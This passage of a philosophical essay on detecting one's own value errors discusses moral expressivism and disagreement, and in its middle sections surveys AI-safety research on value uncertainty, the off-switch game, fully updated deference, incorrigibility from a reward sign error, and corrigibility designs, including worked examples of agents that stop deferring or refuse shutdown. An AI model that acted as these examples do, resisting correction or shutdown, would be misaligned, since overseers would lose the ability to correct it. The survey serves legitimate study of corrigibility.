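This seems too convenient. A doctor who lies awake wondering whether she treats some patients terribly, in a way she will never be able to see, is worried about the patients and needn't have any theory about the nature of morality. If the expressivist tells her that this is impossible in her own case, though possible in her colleague's, he still sounds smug. Refined versions of Blackburn's account have another problem. They tie being wrong so closely to what an improved judge would think that the expressivist may end up committed to a particular moral theory, on which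 an act is wrong just when an ideal observer would disapprove of it. But expressivists meant to explain moral judgements without taking sides on which acts are wrong or why.

### Two ways to keep the thought

Beddor gives up Blackburn's account of doubt instead. On his proposal, when Ava says "I might be mistaken", she is expressing less than complete confidence that eating meat is wrong, not predicting what she would think after some improvement. She can then say without contradiction that her belief might be mistaken even if it would survive every improvement. She is expressing some confidence that eating meat is not wrong, on the supposition that her belief would survive.

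If Beddor is right, Bex-Priestley's conclusion applies only to expressivists who explain doubt in terms of improvement. But expressivists then need an account of moral confidence. It can't be strength of disapproval, because Ava might be very sure that eating meat is slightly wrong, or only half sure that it is very wrong. Beddor suggests that her confidence is the degree to which she plans to have reactions such as blame, and that the seriousness of the wrong corresponds to how severe those reactions are. On this account she still can't say "I'm rationally certain that eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken," but this is a weak objection because the sentence sounds odd on any theory.

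Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, keeps the link with improvement but tries to remove the asymmetry. On his account, one moral outlook is accessible from another if a person could get from the second to the first through a series of changes, each an improvement by the standards of the outlook she holds just before making it. Ava's improvement set contains her present outlook and every outlook accessible from it. The set favours a judgement if, from every outlook in the set, she has reached or can still reach a point where she holds the judgement and no further improvement would make her give it up. In the first version of his theory, a judgement is determinately correct for Ava to hold if and only if her improvement set favours it.

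Ava's set may favour neither answer to a question. If some series of improvements would settle her permanently on the view that eating meat is wrong, and others on the view that it isn't, choosing between them would be arbitrary. Gamester says that in such a case there is no determinate answer, just as there is none about whether a reddish-orange patch is red. He extends this to fundamental disagreements between people with reasonable outlooks. If Ava and a reasonable meat-eater could never agree, neither of them is determinately wrong, so he isn't open to an error that she is immune to. This works only for opponents whose outlooks count as reasonable. Ava would not want to say that there is no answer about torture just because Caligula will never agree with her, so she has to exclude his outlook, and she can do that only by her own standards.

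Gamester also points out that an expressivist can be unsure about expressivism. If realism is true, even her most improved judgements might fail to match the moral facts. So she can coherently think that a stable belief of hers may be false, by supposing that expressivism is false.

### What the realist gains

A realist doesn't need these manoeuvres. For her, "My belief is stable and false" means that the moral facts are not as she believes, and that she would keep the belief through any change she would welcome. She can say this about herself as easily as about Caligula. If ordinary people have this thought, realism makes better sense of it than Blackburn's account does.

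She can state the possibility without having a way to check for it. Suppose she suspects she is fundamentally mistaken in thinking that a man in a coma doesn't matter. She can learn more about comas, imagine herself in his place, look for conflicts among her judgements and talk to his family. She does these things because she thinks they improve her judgement, but a fundamental error is by definition one that would remain after she had done them all.

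The realist also has a problem that Ava can try to avoid. In *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022) describe the "reliability challenge" of explaining why our moral beliefs are generally true. If moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, the realist has to explain why her own judgements track them and Caligula's don't. She can point to his cruelty, but he doesn't regard cruelty as a fault, and Bex-Priestley asks how she knows the faulty judgement is his and not hers.

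### Conceiving of an error and detecting it

In practice, realists and expressivists will look for mistakes in much the same ways. Neither can try every possible improvement, so neither can tell whether an error they haven't found is fundamental or whether they haven't yet had the experience that would expose it. This gives both a reason to keep looking.

People can also find an error without first thinking that their deepest values might be wrong. The administrator who had once been a nurse needed only his judgement about bedsores, not a theory of what it would mean for his values to be mistaken.

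By contrast, the clinic program's designers could store the sentence "This program's utility function is wrong" in its memory, and the program might accurately predict which doctors would agree, but it would still use the same function to choose budgets.

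## Does making an agent uncertain about its values solve the problem?

Some AI researchers have proposed a way to make an agent's doubts about its own values affect its choices. The designers give the agent several candidate utility functions, with a probability for each, and have it treat what people do as evidence about which candidate is right. The agent then scores an action A by

Σ P(Uᵢ | evidence) × EUᵢ(A),

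where EUᵢ(A) is the action's expected utility according to candidate i. The designers also have to put the candidates on a common scale, since the functions themselves don't supply one. If all this works, a value error becomes an ordinary factual error about which candidate is right, and Bayes' rule can correct it.

### Why an uncertain agent might defer

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues made the case for such agents in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, a robot doesn't know whether an action it is considering would benefit or harm the person it works for. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

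Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action would benefit its user by 10 and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she knows what she wants, she will stop the action only when it would harm her, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by deferring to her because she knows something that it doesn't. If it were certain how the action would affect her, it would gain nothing by deferring.

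People also make mistakes. If the robot is certain that the human would gain 10, but she wrongly refuses one time in ten, letting her decide is worth only 9. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

### Three candidate functions

Yudkowsky doubts that this kind of deference would last. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, he describes an AI that assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three candidate utility functions. In the clinic, U₁ might measure patients' ratings, U₂ the relief of suffering, reported or not, and U₃ years of life.

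Suppose the program comes to favour U₁ and draws up a budget to maximise ratings. The staff object and try to shut it down. The program believes they would never do this if U₁ were right, and would be equally likely to do it under U₂ and U₃. By Bayes' rule, the probability of U₁ falls to zero and the other two rise to 1/2 each. The program has found an error in its values the same way it would find one in its beliefs about back pain.

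It now has to decide what to do. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compromise between U₂ and U₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shut down and leave it to the staff | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The staff score only 0.7 because they are less efficient than the program, or because what they want differs a little from the right function. But they will aim at roughly the right thing, while the program would have to guess which function is right or compromise between them, so it prefers to shut down. This holds only if no budget scores well under both functions. If a compromise scored 0.8 under each, the program would choose it instead.

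Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option, in which the agent keeps running, learns more about which function is right, and acts on the answer. If learning lowers the score only slightly, this option might score 0.9 under either function. The agent would then rank deferring to the staff above a compromise but below learning.

This is the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them, and if it can foresee this, it has less reason to defer now. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to make paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI has a reason to listen to people while it is unsure of the colour, but loses that reason once someone tells it the answer is red.

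Making the agent believe that it can't learn any more about which function is right would remove its reason to defer. It had that reason only because it thought that people's behaviour depended on which function was right, and in that case it can learn by watching them. A doubt that no evidence could resolve would not help either, because an agent that will always give U₂ and U₃ equal probability acts exactly like an agent with the single fixed function 0.5 × U₂ + 0.5 × U₃.

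### Wanting to learn

The score of 0.9 assumes that the program judges its future choices by what it will have learned when it makes them. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) shows how easily a designer could get this wrong. It describes an agent that gives equal probability to two values, one that counts only cakes as good and one that counts only deaths as good. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before choosing, it can ask its programmers which value is right.

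If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake a cake or cause three deaths. Scored with its current probabilities, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so the agent prefers not to ask. This calculation is wrong because it uses the agent's current probabilities to score choices it will make with better information. If it asks and hears "cake", the cake is worth 1, and if it hears "death", the deaths are worth 3. Asking is then worth an average of 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

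Correcting the formula does not remove every problem. Suppose the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake", but its probabilities stay at 50% until it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each candidate value later must equal the probability it gives that value now. Ordinary beliefs already meet this condition under Bayes' rule, since anyone who knows what tomorrow's evidence will show should believe it today. Armstrong also requires the condition to hold given any further fact, because an agent could otherwise avoid hearing a statement such as "the right value is the one that's harder to achieve".

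An agent that meets this condition has no motive to seek some answers and avoid others. This helps because it removes one way present values can distort learning. But the condition allows any starting probabilities and any link between what people say and what is right.

### The part that stays fixed

The agent can learn its values from people only if it treats something they do, such as objecting, as evidence about which value function is right. If two clinics install programs with the same three candidate functions, one program might use the nurses' objections as evidence and the other the accountants'. After a few years, both programs can predict exactly what nurses and accountants will object to, but they may have settled on different functions.

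Neither program will discover its mistake through a failed prediction. The program that misread the back-pain trial had a reason to fix its standards of evidence, because patients it expected to get better didn't. A rule for learning values makes testable predictions about what nurses will do, but the claim that nurses' objections show what is right adds no predictions, so the agent has to take that claim as given.

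Arbital uses T for the function that an agent would reach after updating on all the evidence it could get. If T is not what the designers intended, an agent that correctly predicts it will reach T is in the same position as one that had T from the start. It will also use its current updating rule to judge any proposal to replace that rule, just as the clinic program used U to judge U′.

The designers want the agent to believe that its own reasoning about its values will go wrong even after it takes people's objections into account, and that people would do better without it. This is stranger than ordinary doubt, and Arbital compares it to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. Some decision theories can represent the man's situation, but the article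 offers this only as a research direction.

### Is the problem overstated?

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, has argued that fully updated deference is a weak objection to value uncertainty. He assumes that people's true utility function is among the candidates, and asks whether the agent is then right that shutting down would be worse. If U₂ or U₃ is the right function and the scores in the table are accurate, the staff get 0.9 by letting the program learn and only 0.7 by shutting it down, so by their own values they should want it to continue.

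If the agent is wrong about this, Vendrov thinks we should look for the cause of its false belief. The designers may have left the true function out, or given it too little probability. Training may also reward an agent more for acting effectively than for having accurate beliefs. These are serious problems, but he sees them as separate from deference. He also accepts that value uncertainty shifts most of the difficulty to choosing the candidate functions and their starting probabilities, and he is unsure whether that is progress.

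Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that the objection is still strong enough for its supporters' purposes. Many of them expect designers to get the learning rule wrong, and they hoped that an agent open to correction would let people fix the mistake later. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty doesn't make this possible, so the designers still need a rule that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Christiano allows that someone could be more optimistic if that limit is far away, or if research on human values keeps pace with AI.

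Vendrov and Christiano seem to agree that making an agent uncertain about its values works well when the agent can find the right answer, but gives people no protection when it can't.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely the bad case is in an exchange on Astral Codex Ten. Russell objected that the paperclip story requires designers to give zero probability to everything except paperclips. He added that an agent that missed the true function but found one that gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had would probably still leave them much better off than they would be without its help. Yudkowsky answered that every rule anyone knows how to state would lead to values far from human ones. He also said that an agent stops investigating when it no longer expects to learn enough to justify continuing, which can happen long before it is certain.

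### When the right values are not among the candidates

A small programming error can cause the bad case. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that must choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what a person wants. The person knows which value is correct, and the system can learn it from her instructions. But in 10% of cases, a sign error in the system's reward function makes the −50 look like +54.

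The faulty system may learn exactly what the human wants and still draw the wrong conclusion. It always takes the risky action because it values that action at either 2 or 54, and the alternative at only 1. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers her expected result by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, her expected result is negative whatever she does. Telling the system to shut down doesn't help if it uses the same faulty function to decide whether to obey. If the designers hard-code obedience to that one instruction, her expected result rises to 0.9, though Carey shows that this protection fails in slightly more complicated situations.

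Carey points out that earlier proofs in favour of uncertain agents assumed the agent reasons from correct probabilities. To rely on uncertainty alone, designers would have to make the agent unsure about everything that could matter, and no computer could reason over so many possibilities.

Other researchers asked whether an agent could at least notice that the right answer is missing from the possibilities it considers. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), simulated robots receive orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes, and they try to work out what she wants. Robots with a good model of her preferences do better than one that always obeys. A robot whose model leaves out something she cares about obeys too little, and may do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes a robot more obedient and does much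 less harm than leaving out relevant ones.

Milli and colleagues proposed a test based on the person's first order in each of several trials. With one common method of estimating preferences, the robot's estimate should nearly always agree with that order if some candidate could explain it. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often its estimate agrees. If the rate is well below 100%, it concludes that its model is probably missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

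In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tried a similar idea on a real robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm because she wants it further from her body. The robot can represent the arm's height above the table but not its distance from people. Her push happens to lower the arm slightly, so the robot learns to move it closer to the table.

Their method estimates how efficiently a push produced the change that the robot noticed:

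β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here ‖u‖² measures the effort of the push, ‖u\*‖² measures the least effort that would have had the same effect on the features in the robot's model, and k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can act. If the person wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down. A mostly sideways push gives a low β, which suggests she wanted something else, and the robot learns little from it. In an experiment with 12 people, β was significantly higher for corrections to features in the robot's model.

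Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't raise this alarm, because it only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose a nurse restores the money for curtains around the beds on the dementia ward because she wants the patients to have privacy, which none of the clinic program's three candidate functions counts. Under those functions, her action had probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001. If the functions started out equally likely, their probabilities are now 25%, 50% and 25%. The program has become more confident in the second function, which hardly predicted what she did.

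The designers could add a fourth candidate, "none of these", with a starting probability of 1%, and have it assign a probability of 0.1 to each such surprising correction. After one correction, the new candidate's probability rises to about 43%, and after a second, independent one it reaches about 98%. The program now has strong evidence that its list is incomplete, but it has not learned that privacy matters. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a follow-up to the robot-arm work, also reports that a robot learns fewer wrong lessons if it gives less weight to corrections its candidates explain poorly, but that it still does not learn what the person wanted.

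This is encouraging because it lets an agent detect one kind of value error from evidence. It works only if designers include "none of these" in the agent's list of theories about what matters, and people make corrections that the listed theories don't predict. If nobody in the clinic speaks up for the man in the coma, every correction may fit the theory that only ratings matter.

Later work has made the approach more practical without removing these requirements. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants to help people build structures without knowing the plan in advance. The assistants handled more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A longer list is more likely to include the right goal, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that these agents, though uncertain which utility function a person has, still assume that she has one. If human values don't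 take that form, every candidate is wrong, however long the list is.

### Making correction the aim

A different approach is to build a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction even when it sees no mistake. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose that the agent's overriding aim should be to help designated people guide, correct and control it. Any other goal would give it a reason to protect that goal from change. Max Harms also hoped that a mostly corrigible agent would help people find its remaining flaws, so that they could be fixed. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, however, argues that corrigibility is especially hard to train into an AI and gets harder as the AI becomes more capable.

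*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps an ordinary task but ranks it below deference and other safety aims, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead changes how the agent scores its actions. The agent gets the option of refusing any correction at no cost. It then receives, for each action, the value that the action would have had if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting:

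reward = value if it refuses + δ if it accepts.

Suppose an action is worth 10 to the agent if it refuses a correction and 4 if it accepts, because the correction would end its project. The new reward is 10 for refusing and 10.1 for accepting, which includes a bonus of 0.1. The agent receives this reward when it chooses and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to protect its future.

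Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not include its own preservation, and that the agent performs as well as before until someone asks for a correction. In one test in a simple simulation, agents with the new reward usually behaved as intended, while four alternatives almost never did.

These designs rely on people, rather than the agent, to notice errors in its values and know what should replace them. Hudson acknowledges that a useful correction may not exist, such as when the agent's work is beyond human understanding, and that serious damage may happen before any correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that being corrigible and doing good are logically independent. For example, the clinic program could accept every correction from a manager who cares only about ratings.

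### A flaw in a written aim

Someone also has to write down what accepting correction means. Harms published a formula for the power that an agent should give to the person it serves. In a simplified version, it is the average of

v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)),

where v and v′ are possible human values drawn at random. The function f describes what the agent brings about. Its first entry is what the person really values, and its second is what her actions suggest that she values. Harms expected an agent that maximised this difference to do whatever people's actions asked for.

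The example of a patient ordering a drink shows what went wrong. She is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The drink she wants is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and a spoiled drink is worth −1. There are four equally likely pairs of v and v′. When v and v′ are the same, the terms cancel, so the difference is 0 whatever the agent does.

An obedient agent always brings what she orders. When v is tea and v′ is coffee, the first term is 1, because she orders tea and gets it. The second is 0, because she orders coffee and gets it, and coffee is worth nothing to someone who wants tea. The difference is therefore 1, and it is also 1 when the drinks are swapped. It is 0 when v and v′ are the same drink, so the average over all four pairs is 0.5.

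An agent could instead obey only when the order differs from what she really wants, and spoil the drink when they match. The first term is still 1, but the second is now −1, so the difference is 2 and the average is 1. The formula ranks this agent above the obedient one. In real life people usually order what they want, so this agent would usually spoil their drinks.

Harms found the flaw himself while working through a toy problem at someone else's request. He had warned readers not to trust his mathematics, and few people had checked it closely. None of the researchers who read his work seems to have noticed the flaw. Dropping the subtracted term would remove it, but the agent might then favour common values whenever a person's wishes were unclear. Harms now recommends discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale, though he still thinks corrigibility is the right aim.

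He could recognise the mistake because he knew what he had meant by power, and that clearly didn't include spoiling someone's tea. Even so, he and his readers missed the mistake until he worked through a particular case. An agent built to maximise the formula could have done the same calculation much sooner, and would have concluded that spoiling the tea was the better policy.

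## When is disagreement, or a value's origin, evidence that the value is wrong?

Max Harms found the flaw in his formula only because someone asked him to work through an example. An agent that can't find its own mistakes may benefit from listening to people who think it has made one. Criticism can change a person without counting as evidence, but sometimes disagreement is evidence of a mistake even if the critic gives no argument.

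Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's judgement is rather than about the question being judged. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that makes people bad at algebra. People who take it feel as clear-headed as ever, and in recordings of his earlier sessions he sees himself heatedly defending answers that are plainly wrong. He then swallows a pill that has an even chance of being the drug, solves a problem and feels sure of the answer. He ought to be much less sure than usual, although the pill has no bearing on the right answer. A friend who solves the same problem without taking a pill has no such reason for doubt.

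Learning that other people reject a terminal value, or that it came from an unreliable source, can be evidence that the value is wrong. This evidence bears on the claim that matches the value, such as the claim that only reported satisfaction matters when dividing a clinic's budget. It can therefore correct an agent only if the agent's values respond in some way to its beliefs about them.

### Judging the critic fairly

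Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. The first could reason that since the answer is $43, his friend has made a mistake and her answer gives him no reason to doubt his own. If this reasoning were good, he could dismiss any number of experts the same way. Christensen rules it out with a principle he calls Independence. When someone judges how reliable a critic is on a question, he must not rely on the reasoning that led to his own answer. Without that reasoning, the first friend has no more reason to trust himself than to trust her, so he should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

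Independence does let him use facts about how he reasoned. If he had worked the sum out several times on paper and on a calculator, he could stay confident of $43 even if his friend claimed to have been just as careful. Two people who both take that much care almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened, such as one of them joking or hallucinating. He can be surer that he isn't doing either than that she isn't. He could have reasoned this way before he saw the bill, so the reasoning doesn't assume the answer is $43.

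*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to the principle and defends a revised version that lets people keep their beliefs in more cases of disagreement. Some version of the principle seems hard to avoid. As Christensen points out, the arithmetic conclusively supports $43. If the first friend gave the arithmetic its full weight, nothing he learned about her or about pills could lower his confidence.

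### The reliability calculation

An agent is 95% sure of a value claim when it meets a critic who denies it. Let r be the probability that the critic answers such a question correctly. She denies the claim with probability 1 − r if it is true and with probability r if it is false, so by Bayes' rule

P(claim | denial) = 0.95(1 − r) / (0.95(1 − r) + 0.05r).

| How often the critic is right | The agent's confidence after her denial |
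|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 30% | 98% |

If an agent thinks it is 95% likely to be right, disagreement from a critic who is right 95% of the time lowers its confidence to 50%. Disagreement from a critic who is right half the time has no effect. If the critic is right only 30% of the time, the agent becomes more confident, because her disagreement is evidence that the agent is right. Elga (2006) accepts this last result in *Reflection and Disagreement*: someone who thinks a friend has been wrong often enough on related questions should become more confident in his own view when she disagrees.

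The agent has to estimate r. Suppose the administrator who cares only about ratings is 95% sure that nothing else matters in dividing the budget, and the nurse who runs the dementia ward disagrees. To estimate her reliability, he scores her answers to ten earlier yes-or-no questions about what the clinic should have done, and marks her right on three. Her objection therefore raises his confidence to 98%. Someone who also cared about unreported suffering might give the opposite answer to all ten questions, mark the nurse right on seven, and conclude that her objection should lower his confidence to 89%. The administrator's estimate of her reliability depends on the same values that led to his answer to the disputed question, even though he didn't use that answer to score her.

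Elga describes a purer case of the same mistake. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them assumes, whenever they disagree, that he has a 70% chance of being right. After a hundred disagreements, he will conclude that he was right in about seventy of them and is the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because he has learned only that they disagree. The administrator also has no independent record of the right answers to his ten questions.

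### Ann and Beth

Elga concludes that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. He defines a peer on a question as someone they would expect, before thinking it through, to be as likely as they are to be right if the two of them disagreed. Thoughtful people disagree about most moral questions, but Elga thinks this rule doesn't require people to suspend judgement on almost all of them, because people rarely regard their moral opponents as peers.

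His example is Ann and Beth, two friends from opposite ends of politics who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about it.

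Beth could object that she disputes those other views too, and that Ann should set aside the whole cluster. Elga answers that Ann would then have no definite opinion of Beth's moral judgement, so r in the formula would be undefined. Even if Ann admires Beth's mathematics, manners and taste in films, she can't infer anything about Beth's ethics from them without a view about which abilities go with good moral judgement, and that view is part of what she has set aside.

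Christensen is less sure about this. Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, which might support a rough estimate. He thinks that the pressure to change one's mind fades gradually as a disagreement widens, and he compares two rules that treat the widest disagreements differently:

- Move towards the critic's view unless you have good independent reason to think that you are more likely to be right.
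- Move towards the critic's view to the extent that you have good independent reason to think that she is as likely to be right as you are.

Suppose Ann meets a man in a foil hat who says that almost everyone is deluded, and that Elvis told him so. He disputes so many of her beliefs that she has few undisputed ones left to use in judging either of them. The stricter rule would make her give up nearly everything she believes. Christensen prefers the milder rule, which lets her keep her beliefs.

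Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, applies the milder rule to ethics. She finds disagreement most worrying when it comes from a friend who shares your moral views on everything except abortion, because you have so much common ground on which to judge her. It is least worrying when it comes from Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who rejects all your moral views. Kieran Setiya had argued that giving way to peers would lead to "a devastating skepticism" about ethics. He imagined a stranger who agrees with us about everything outside ethics but thinks, for example, that we should be utterly selfish, and wrote that "We should not defer to moral monsters but condemn them". Vavova agrees that we should not defer to moral monsters, but says we never had independent reason to count the stranger as a peer.

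Setiya had answered this sort of defence by arguing that if there is no fact about how reliable the stranger is, it should also be unsettled how confident we may be, which is no better than the scepticism we wanted to avoid. Vavova replies that a rule about disagreement covers only one kind of evidence, so where the rule doesn't apply, rationality in general may still allow us to rely on the reasons we already had.

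This defence is reasonable for people whose values are roughly right, but it works equally well for Caligula. He has no independent reason to count his victims as moral peers, so their horror need not lower his confidence that suffering is good. The stricter rule would lower his confidence, but only by making everyone less confident about everything. Disagreement therefore helps an agent most when it has one bad value among many good ones, and least when its values are bad throughout.

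### Looking for an independent check

Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that we have less independent reason to trust our moral views than we suppose. *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2019) sets out McGrath's reasoning. If you think your train leaves at quarter past, Alice thinks it leaves at half past, and you have no more reason to suspect her of a mistake than yourself, you don't know when it leaves. McGrath thinks we are in this position about the death penalty, eating meat, and how much to give to the poor. We can tell which weather forecasters are reliable because everyone can see whether it rained, but every proposed check on moral experts is itself controversial.

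In a 1990 dispute about probability, experiments helped end a disagreement that argument had not. A reader asked the columnist Marilyn vos Savant about a game show with a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the others. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Vos Savant advised switching, and readers with doctorates in mathematics wrote to tell her she was wrong. Her further arguments did not end the controversy. According to Cosker-Rowland, it died down only after she and her magazine collected the results of about 1,000 school experiments, which showed that switching improves the odds. A disagreement about whether an unconscious patient's pain matters can't be resolved this way, because no experiment can test the answer.

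Factual claims don't always have such a check either. Jason Decker and Daniel Groll objected that McGrath's standard would stop us from knowing the age of the Earth, because some pastors who think it is under 10,000 years old say that God planted the fossils to mislead us. Cosker-Rowland replies that nearly everyone, apparently including the pastors, accepts that we shouldn't believe in kinds of things we don't need in order to explain the evidence. A shared standard can settle a question when observation can't. Ann and Beth also share some standards, for example that a moral argument shouldn't depend on false claims about medicine.

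In *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, King (2011) argued that McGrath's key premise was poorly supported and probably false. Sherman (2014) reports in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that McGrath then accepted one important exception. Abolitionists had good reason to think they were better judges of slavery than their opponents, because money from the slave trade had probably distorted their opponents' judgement. They could see this without first settling whether slavery was wrong. Nobody has shown by a direct test that financial interests make moral views less accurate, but people have often seen such interests distort other kinds of judgement, such as a dealer's opinion of the car he is selling.

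Counting how many people hold a view is a much worse check. The philosopher David Killoren suggested that most of our peers and superiors throughout history may have found slavery acceptable. Sherman doubts this, partly because the views that survive from the past mostly belong to the powerful, who were most likely to benefit from slavery. Historical records leave out the people with the strongest objection, as the clinic's survey does.

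### Where a value came from

A person's upbringing can raise the same suspicion about their values as a slave trader's income raises about his. Sher (2001) points out in *But I Could Be Wrong* that with a sufficiently different upbringing and set of experiences, any of us would almost certainly have had very different moral beliefs and different habits of moral judgement. The influence on our habits makes the problem worse, because we use them to check our beliefs.

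The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a case in which researchers traced a value's origin. Some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attributed this to a "culture of honour" that permits harsh responses even to small insults. Many early Southern settlers were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violent revenge helped deter cattle thieves.

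Suppose a man from such a family feels he must fight when insulted, and cares about this for its own sake. Then he reads the history. It suggests that he would have this feeling whether or not honour demanded fighting, though it doesn't prove that honour makes no such demand. By Bayes' rule, a feeling that is equally likely in either case is no evidence about what honour demands. If the feeling was his only reason for being 95% sure that he must fight, he should return to the level of confidence that is justified without it, which will depend on the rest of his values.

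Richard Joyce, a philosopher who defends this kind of argument, imagines learning that someone once slipped you a pill that causes people to believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. In that case, you should suspend the belief until you have looked it up, after which the pill no longer matters. Similarly, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained their results. An agent with a badly formed terminal value has no obvious source to check it against.

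In "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), Roger White doubted that learning where a belief came from usually threatens it in any special way. An example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen helps explain why. Cohen studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of how the world is. He realised he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, where Quine taught. If Harvard's graduates are his peers, their disagreement already gives him a reason for doubt. But if he has independent reason to think Harvard taught the subject badly, he needn't worry about what he would have believed there.

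White's doubt seems right about Cohen but less so about the man with the fists. If everyone he knew shared his sense of honour, he would have no disagreement to learn from, but he could still learn from the history of the herders that this agreement was weak evidence that they were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that disagreement may be a symptom of an unreliable way of forming beliefs, which may also produce beliefs that nobody disputes.

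### Street's Darwinian dilemma

If one process formed all of our values, this kind of argument might count against them all at once. Sharon Street made the best-known case for this in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She argues that natural selection has deeply influenced what people value. We care about our children and return favours at least partly because our ancestors who did so left more descendants. Moral realists who think that truths about value are independent of our attitudes must then choose between two answers:

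- **Selection had nothing to do with those truths.** It would then be a remarkable coincidence if our values were correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
- **Selection favoured ancestors who could detect those truths.** Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving children, and that is enough to explain why caring spread, whether or not children really matter.

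Street concludes that we should give up this kind of realism. If what is valuable depends on our own attitudes, our values can be roughly right without a coincidence. According to *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, the evolutionary challenge arguably applies to every form of moral objectivism, including more relaxed kinds of realism.

Street argues that we can test a value only against our other values, which selection also influenced, so realists can't assume that thousands of years of reflection have corrected whatever selection got wrong.

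Katia Vavova replied in "Debunking Evolutionary Debunking" (2014) that the argument can't show that selection has probably led us astray. To show this, we would have to compare the values selection favoured with the right ones. If children do matter, then selection pushed us in the right direction on this point. We can't assume that they matter, since this is one of the beliefs in question. But if we set aside every belief about what matters, we also have no reason to think that selection pushed us the wrong way. To use Street's comparison, a sailor who doesn't know where Bermuda is can't tell that the wind has taken her off course.

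A defender of Street could say that we might have ended up with many different sets of values, and only one of them is right. This would be a strong reply if we knew that every possible set was equally likely to be the right one. But that is another claim about value, and we have no more independent support for it than for the claim that children matter. Vavova's "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) applies her rule about disagreement to the origins of beliefs in general. She argues that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think it mistaken, and that learning that something irrelevant caused the belief may or may not give them such a reason.

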